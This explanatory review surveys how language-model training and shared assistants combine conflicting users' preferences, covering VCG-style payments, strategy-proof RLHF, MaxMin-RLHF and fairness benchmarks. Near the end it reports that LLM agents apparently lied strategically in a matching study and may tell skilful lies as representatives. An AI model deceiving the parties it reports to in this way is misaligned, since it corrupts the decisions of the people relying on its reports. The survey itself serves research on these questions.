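A developer could ask each group for its own reward model instead of pooling comparisons. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a service that does this for groups such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group also reports its size. The service then trains one model to maximize the sum of the groups' expected rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

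Rewards can't be negative, and each group's rewards must either have a maximum of 1 or add up to 1 over all possible answers. Setting the maximum to 1 resembles range normalization, but it doesn't set the worst answer's reward to 0. A group whose rewards run from 0.9 to 1 therefore has far less influence than one whose rewards run from 0 to 1, and it can gain influence by understating its reward for its worst answer.

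Sun and colleagues prove that a group benefits from such a lie whatever the other groups report, provided the group isn't indifferent among all answers and its lowest true reward is above zero. If its lowest reward is zero, the group can still benefit from lying under a condition they consider very likely to hold. Small exaggerations work more reliably here than in the original car example because the trained model gives every answer some probability, and changing the reported rewards shifts those probabilities.

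To restore honesty, the service charges each group for the loss it causes the others. The service calculates how well the others would have done, after the penalty, if it had trained the model without that group. The group pays the difference between that result and what the others get when the group is included. This extends the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* payment from auction theory.

Suppose the assistant starts by picking each of the four car plans equally often, and the penalty is moderate (a weight of 0.25 on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with utilities from 0 to 1). The table shows how the results change when Ben reports that P is worth 0 to him instead of 20. All results are in points from 0 to 100.

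| Ben's report | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Ben's payment | What Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66 | 49 | 13 | 36 |
| P at 0 | 56 | 58 | 23 | 35 |

The lie gains Ben 9 points but raises his payment by 10. An honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. With common penalties, any other payment rule that makes honest reporting a group's best choice can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

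Calculating the payments exactly takes one more training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest reusing saved versions of the model, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can make some payments negative. They tested the payments on Llama 2 models with two pairs of groups. In the first pair, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. The second pair disagreed about summaries. To save computing time, they chose from a set of blended models instead of retraining for each report. A group got a better model by exaggerating its size or its differences from the other group, but in every case honesty left it best off after payment.

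The normalization stops a group from multiplying its rewards by ten, and it lets a group's reported size determine its weight. It also allows a completely flat reward, which is needed in the proof that the payments are essentially unique. In the experiments, Sun and colleagues rescaled all rewards to run from 0 to 1 because the reward models' outputs had different scales. These are practical reasons to normalize, and none of them shows that a point of reward matters equally to every group.

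The payments also assume that one point per member is worth the same amount of money to every group. If a hospital would pay twice that amount, it does best by claiming twice as many members as it has. The service would then maximize what groups are willing to pay, which favours rich groups.

### What one dishonest annotator can do

Developers can't easily charge annotators for their opinions, so in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for a method that works without payments. They assume each annotator's reward is linear in known features, and they aim to maximize average utility.

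A single dishonest annotator can ruin the result of an earlier method that maximizes a cautious estimate of average utility. In one example, an annotator who strongly disagrees with everyone else exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The final model's average utility can then be almost zero, even though nearly the highest possible utility was achievable. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much damage an ordinary dishonest annotator would do.

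Requiring full strategy-proofness also lowers the average utility that a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the limits on strategy-proof voting described earlier to prove that, with k annotators, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average utility. With ten annotators, the guarantee is at most a tenth of the best, however much data the developer collects.

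The paper's own algorithm, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, is only approximately strategy-proof. It estimates each annotator's feature weights separately, along with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. Then it picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

As in the Moral Machine analysis, a median is harder to manipulate than an average. If three users want the car in town for two, three and five hours a week, the median stays at three even if the user who wants five claims to want eight. With several features, this protection holds only if the model can adjust each feature independently. If adding detail always made an answer less warm, an annotator might lie about detail to influence warmth.

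Under that assumption, the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, as long as the comparisons cover the relevant answers well. The loss in average utility has two parts, roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators and d is the number of features. Adding annotators reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

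The first part shrinks because the analysis draws annotators' weights at random from a ball centred on zero, so the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows. Real tastes can be more lopsided. If 60% of people slightly dislike jokes and 40% love them, the median weight on jokes stays negative even if the average is strongly positive, so the majority's preference prevails.

### Replacing the sum

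Chakraborty and colleagues focused mainly on minorities. In one test, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. GPT-2, a small model, was trained on a single reward and wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group outnumbered it ten to one, accuracy for that group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

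MaxMin-RLHF first sorts annotators into groups. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains the language model in small steps, each aimed at the group that currently has the lowest expected reward.

| Training method | Win rate for the larger group | Win rate for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups of 10 to 1 | 54–56% | 45–46% |
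| Single reward, equal groups | 54–56% | 52–54% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 55–58% | 56–60% |

The win rates measure how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before this training, on three pairs of groups. MaxMin-RLHF helped the smaller group without visibly hurting the larger one. But balancing the data alone produced about half of that improvement or more. The test had only 50 prompts, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to one prompt.

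Harsanyi's point about Rawls applies here too. Finding the worst-off group requires comparing how well off people are, but Bradley-Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero. On the original car scales, the worst-off rule picks M, where the lower utility is 57. If we add 50 to all of Ben's utilities, the rule picks P, where the lower utility is now 70. Developers who use this objective therefore have to decide what counts as equally well off.

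Later work has looked for less extreme objectives. *Projection Optimization* (2025) combines rewards with a weighted p-norm, which raises each reward to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. A p of 1 gives the ordinary sum, and lower values give more priority to low rewards. In the car example, any p below about 0.97 selects the compromise. *APPA* (2026) compares weights that adapt during training with two fixed objectives, the average and the minimum. On one dataset, adaptive weights raised the worst-off group's alignment score from 0.66–0.72 before training to 0.81–0.84. Training on the minimum consistently gave that group lower scores than adaptive weights did, so aiming directly at the worst-off group isn't always the best way to help it.

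Nash bargaining avoids the arbitrary zero by measuring gains from a disagreement point. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that improve fairness and stop one group from dominating, but warns that how these methods behave depends strongly on the chosen welfare function. Nash bargaining also loses the payments that gave people a reason to report their preferences honestly, because Sun and colleagues' construction needs an objective that is a sum.

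*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that treats goals, such as accuracy and brevity, as the parties to a bargain. At each step, the method calculates which change to the model would improve each goal, then combines these changes using weights chosen so that each is about one divided by that goal's gain from the step. The scale of the rewards then cancels out, as in the car example, unless a weight reaches the limits that keep training stable.

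If the bargainers were people, the current model would be the disagreement point at every step, so the result would depend heavily on the starting model. If that model always gave Ana the car, no change could help Ben without hurting her, and exact bargaining would leave him with 20 points however long training lasted.

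## Assistants shared by several users

Training gives a model its general habits, but the trade-off between Ana and Ben comes up again whenever they both write to the same assistant. Most chat software isn't built for this. Yang and colleagues point out that developers train models on conversations with one user. When several people take part, the software usually pastes their messages, labeled with their names, into a single user's turn.

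### Obeying a set order of priority

The benchmark Muses-Bench tests 26 models on three workplace tasks. In the first, two to ten users with different levels of authority send requests, some of which conflict. The model has to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out. In the second, the model guards confidential information such as salary data. It should answer authorized users and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim to have permission. In the third, the model schedules a meeting for people who are free at different times. In half of these cases, it has to ask for some of the constraints.

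GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has the highest average score, 90.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 87.0. Scheduling is the hardest task. GLM-5.3 finds a valid time in 80.1% of cases, and no other model gets above 73.1%. Models also follow instructions less well when users' requests conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's execution accuracy, the share of required constraints its answers satisfy, falls from 94.2% to 86.8%. The same model almost never leaks confidential information, but it properly serves authorized users only about 60% of the time.

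Yang and colleagues define the assistant's objective as maximizing a weighted sum of users' utilities, but they fix the weights, utilities and allowed actions in advance. The highest-ranking user has absolute priority in the first task, a list of names determines the outcome in the second, and all users have equal weight in the third. Yang and colleagues say they test compliance with explicit policies, "not general preference aggregation".

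In the shared-car example, absolute priority would make the exchange rate k effectively zero if Ana outranked Ben, and infinite if he outranked her. The assistant would choose either her errand (P) or his appointment (Q), never the compromise (M). A perfect score on the first task therefore wouldn't measure how a model treats two users of equal rank.

Follow-up tests suggest that much of the difficulty is in keeping track of people. When a single organizer gave the same constraints on everybody's behalf, four models' success rates at scheduling meetings were 15 to 32 percentage points higher. In one failed case, Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30 just after a participant had written that he couldn't make that time.

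Another test gave the highest authority to users with junior job titles and told the models that titles didn't matter. Three of four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. Claude seems to have given some weight to job titles despite the instructions.

### When nobody names a rule

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* studies two users with equal standing who rate five options. In 1,200 of its cases, the option with the highest total rating differs from the option that is best for the less satisfied user. The same conflict arises with the shared car, where P has the highest total (120) but M has the highest minimum (57).

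When the users asked only for a joint recommendation, three recent models named a single option in 93% to 98% of these conflicts and rarely asked first how to combine the ratings. The table shows how often the named option had the highest total. Almost all the models' other choices were best for the less satisfied user.

| Model | Highest total, synthetic ratings | Highest total, real film ratings | Choice changed when the prompt was repeated |
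|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 10.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks consistently utilitarian on synthetic ratings but not on film ratings. All three models could follow a rule when given one, and each chose correctly in all 500 trials that specified whether to maximize the total or the minimum. When users said that the model should not settle the trade-off itself, all three almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose. Ana and Ben could get the same help by adding a sentence to their request, but they would need to know there was a choice to make.

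People who share an assistant can't rely on its explanation to find out which rule it used to combine their preferences. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) had four small models recommend items to groups of four people. Three of the models produced lists that mostly resembled those you would get by adding up the ratings. But when one of these three, Llama 3.1, had 25 items to choose from, 76% of its explanations cited popularity without defining it.

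### How models divide goods

Other researchers have compared models' choices with people's. In a 2007 experiment, Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe asked people for the fairest way to divide a few indivisible goods, sometimes with money as well. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave the same ten problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They ran each problem 100 times per model.

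The second column below illustrates four standards of fairness or efficiency, using a simple problem of theirs with two people and three goods. The other columns show how often answers to the ten original problems met each standard. An answer can meet more than one standard.

| Standard | Example: value to each person | People | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap between people | 35 and 35 | 30.7% | 6.5–8.5% |
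| Nobody prefers another's share | 45 and 40 | 43.8% | 25.8–51.1% |
| Best for the worst-off person | 45 and 65 | 34.4% | 13.6–33.3% |
| Highest total | 80 and 40 | 12.4% | 16.8–36.2% |

People chose the most equal division about four times as often as the models did. Hosseini and Khanna treat this difference as a failure of alignment with human values, but it may not be one, because the equal division in the example throws one good away and is worse for both people than any of the other three. In nine of the ten original problems, the most equal division was wasteful in the same way. A weighted sum with positive weights, range normalization, variance normalization and Nash bargaining would all reject such a division.

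The remaining problem is better evidence of a real difference between people and the models. It includes some money, and one division of the money and goods makes three people exactly equal without wasting anything. People proposed this division 55% of the time, GPT-4o 8%, Gemini 2%, and the other two models never.

The models' answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a short menu of divisions instead of asking for a proposal, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. The models' explanations suggest that the change occurred because, when they had to construct a division, they often gave each good to whoever valued it most, which rarely leads to equal results. The order in which the prompt listed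 people and goods also affected the answers. The same model may therefore treat Ana and Ben one way when it drafts their schedule and another way when it picks from four finished schedules.

Telling a model what to care about helped only a little. When told to care about minimizing inequality, GPT-4o produced the most equal division about 17% of the time, and the other models did much worse. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found it more effective to state the objective as a formula and leave out the word "fairness", because models otherwise mix the objective with their own ideas of what is fair. Without a formula, several models told to be fair still tended to favour total welfare over equal benefits.

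This tendency doesn't extend to every subject. In the medical dilemmas of *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models chose justice more often than any of three competing ethical principles. They mostly treated justice as giving everyone equal resources, and less often as helping those in greatest need. An assistant that did the same might offer Ana and Ben equal time with the car even if Ben's appointment were urgent.

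Ana and Ben might also each send an AI representative to negotiate. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recipients of a share. The models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra, were generally stricter than people about which shares they would accept. They also agreed to trades that benefited both sides in over 80% of cases, compared with fewer than half for people.

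The question again affected which standard the models applied. When asked "Do you find your share acceptable?", three models mostly reasoned by comparing their share with a proportional one or with what others got, but when offered a swap, they mostly reasoned about their own gain. A strict representative could reject the compromise when Ana herself would have accepted it.

### Unequal shares and persuasion

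The Social Welfare Function benchmark tests models over a long series of decisions. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had each of 20 models assign tasks to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. Each of the 63 simulations contains 50 tasks and runs for about 100 rounds, because the model can reassign a task that a recipient fails. Tasks stand for job opportunities, so a recipient with more tasks counts as better off.

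The benchmark measures efficiency as successes relative to costs. It measures equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of tasks and 1 when one recipient has them all. The overall score is efficiency multiplied by equality.

| Who or what assigns the tasks | Equality | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
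| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Always the recipient with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the recipients with the best record | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian default and produce severe inequality for the sake of efficiency. All 20 models did produce more inequality than random choice, but they weren't good at maximizing efficiency. The most efficient model scored 69.46 on efficiency, less than 60% of what a simple rule achieved by favouring recipients with good records. Fifteen of the 20 had a lower overall score than random choice. This is partly because some models, especially those that rank highly as chatbots, relied more on the public ratings they were given at the start than on the recipients' actual results. Some of the inequality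 therefore came from reputation and added little efficiency.

"Utilitarian" also has a special meaning here. Each task adds one unit to somebody's welfare, so it raises the recipients' total welfare by the same amount whoever benefits. The models favoured output, which is different from the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities.

Small changes to the instructions shifted the balance between equality and efficiency. Shi and colleagues promised ten of the models a reward for equal distribution, or threatened them with penalties for inequality. Each message raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat, which raised its equality from 0.49 to 0.72 and reduced its efficiency by about a quarter. Appeals to social norms or to fairness as a value had much weaker effects. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning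 lowered its equality from 0.59 to 0.45.

Whoever writes an assistant's standing instructions can therefore change how it weighs people's interests against each other with a sentence or two, perhaps without meaning to. The simulation doesn't show whether Ben could do the same in the chat, because all the persuasion came from the people running the simulation rather than from a recipient who wanted more.

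### What the studies leave untested

Without a stated rule, the weight an assistant gives one user's preferences relative to another's seems to depend on the model, the subject, the wording and sometimes chance, so Ana and Ben have no single default to learn and plan around.

None of the studies examines normalization. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* has both users rate options on the same scale and treats their points as comparable. In Hosseini and Khanna's three-good example, each person's values add up to 100, so getting nothing is worth 0 to both people and getting everything is worth 100. Range normalization therefore gives the same result as the plain sum. To detect normalization, researchers would have to change only one person's scale.

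The studies also don't show how a shared assistant handles users who misreport their preferences. Some simulated users in Muses-Bench lie, but about their permissions. Research on AI agents suggests that this gap matters. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that match participants to places, such as pupils to schools. Under a rule known to reward false reports, agents that knew everyone's preferences seemed to lie strategically. Under a more complicated rule, their lies often backfired. If Ana and Ben let AI representatives report for them, those representatives may tell the assistant more skilful lies than Ana or Ben would think of.

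These studies also included no users whose ratings hid how much the result mattered to them, such as someone whose ratings didn't reveal that an appointment was life-saving, or someone who gave strong ratings but hardly cared about the result.

### An experiment to tell the rules apart

An experiment could cover these gaps by changing one feature of the car example at a time. The assistant would learn Ana's and Ben's utilities for the four plans, and that both trips are routine and matter about equally, so a weighted sum would start from a k of 1. Researchers would then make one of four changes:

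| Version | Weighted sum based on stakes | Range normalization | Variance normalization | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | P | P | M | M |
| The clinic confirms that Ben's life is at risk (k = 50) | **Q** | P | M | M |
| The list includes losing Ana's thesis (Z) | P | **Q** | **Q** | M |
| The list includes Ben's trip three times, by different routes | P | P | **P** | M |
| Ben gets the car if they can't agree | P | P | M | **Q** |

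Bold letters mark a change from the original, and each rule has its own pattern. The clinic's letter affects only the weighted sum, the repeated trip affects only variance normalization, and the new default affects only Nash bargaining. The only thing that affects range normalization is the lost thesis.

A further version would multiply Ben's scores by ten and state that his scale runs to 1,000. Each of the four rules would still pick the same option as before. An assistant that adds up the raw scores would switch from P to Q. One that picks the option with the highest minimum raw score would switch from M to P, because P's lower score is now 100 and M's is 62.

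Real models won't follow any pattern perfectly. P beats M by only one point in the original table, so researchers should generate a few hundred similar tables with clearer winners. They should also repeat each prompt, because the same model often answers the same prompt differently. To detect a shift of ten percentage points reliably, they would need about 400 runs of each version. Half of the runs could leave the rule open to find the assistant's default, and the other half could state a rule as a formula to check whether the assistant follows it. In some runs, researchers should provide the clinic's letter only if the assistant asks why the trips matter.

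The next stage would add users who have a reason to lie. Volunteers or AI representatives would play Ana and Ben and earn money according to assigned utilities that the assistant can't see. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a useful program that works out the result of every possible ballot to find the lies that benefit a voter most. If Ben scores four plans in steps of ten, he can submit only 14,641 different reports, so a computer could find his best lie under each rule. Researchers could then see whether participants discover it, how much Ben gains and how much Ana loses.

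A trial in real households would show whether people accept the results. Researchers would randomly assign each household one of the rules for a few months, with medical emergencies always taking priority. They could count how often users overrule the assistant and check whether users' reports become more extreme over time.

More extreme reports could mean that people are lying or that their needs have changed. To tell these apart, the assistant could occasionally let one person decide alone. Suppose Ben has reported that Ana's errand is worth 0 to him, the same as leaving the car parked. On a day when only he decides, the assistant offers him either her errand for certain or a 10% chance of his own trip, with the car staying parked otherwise. If his report is true, he should take the gamble, but if the errand is really worth 20 to him, he'll choose the errand. The assistant would have to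 promise not to use his answer in later decisions, or he would have a reason to lie here too.

To compare Ben's stakes with Ana's, the trial would still need outside information, such as the clinic's urgency ratings.
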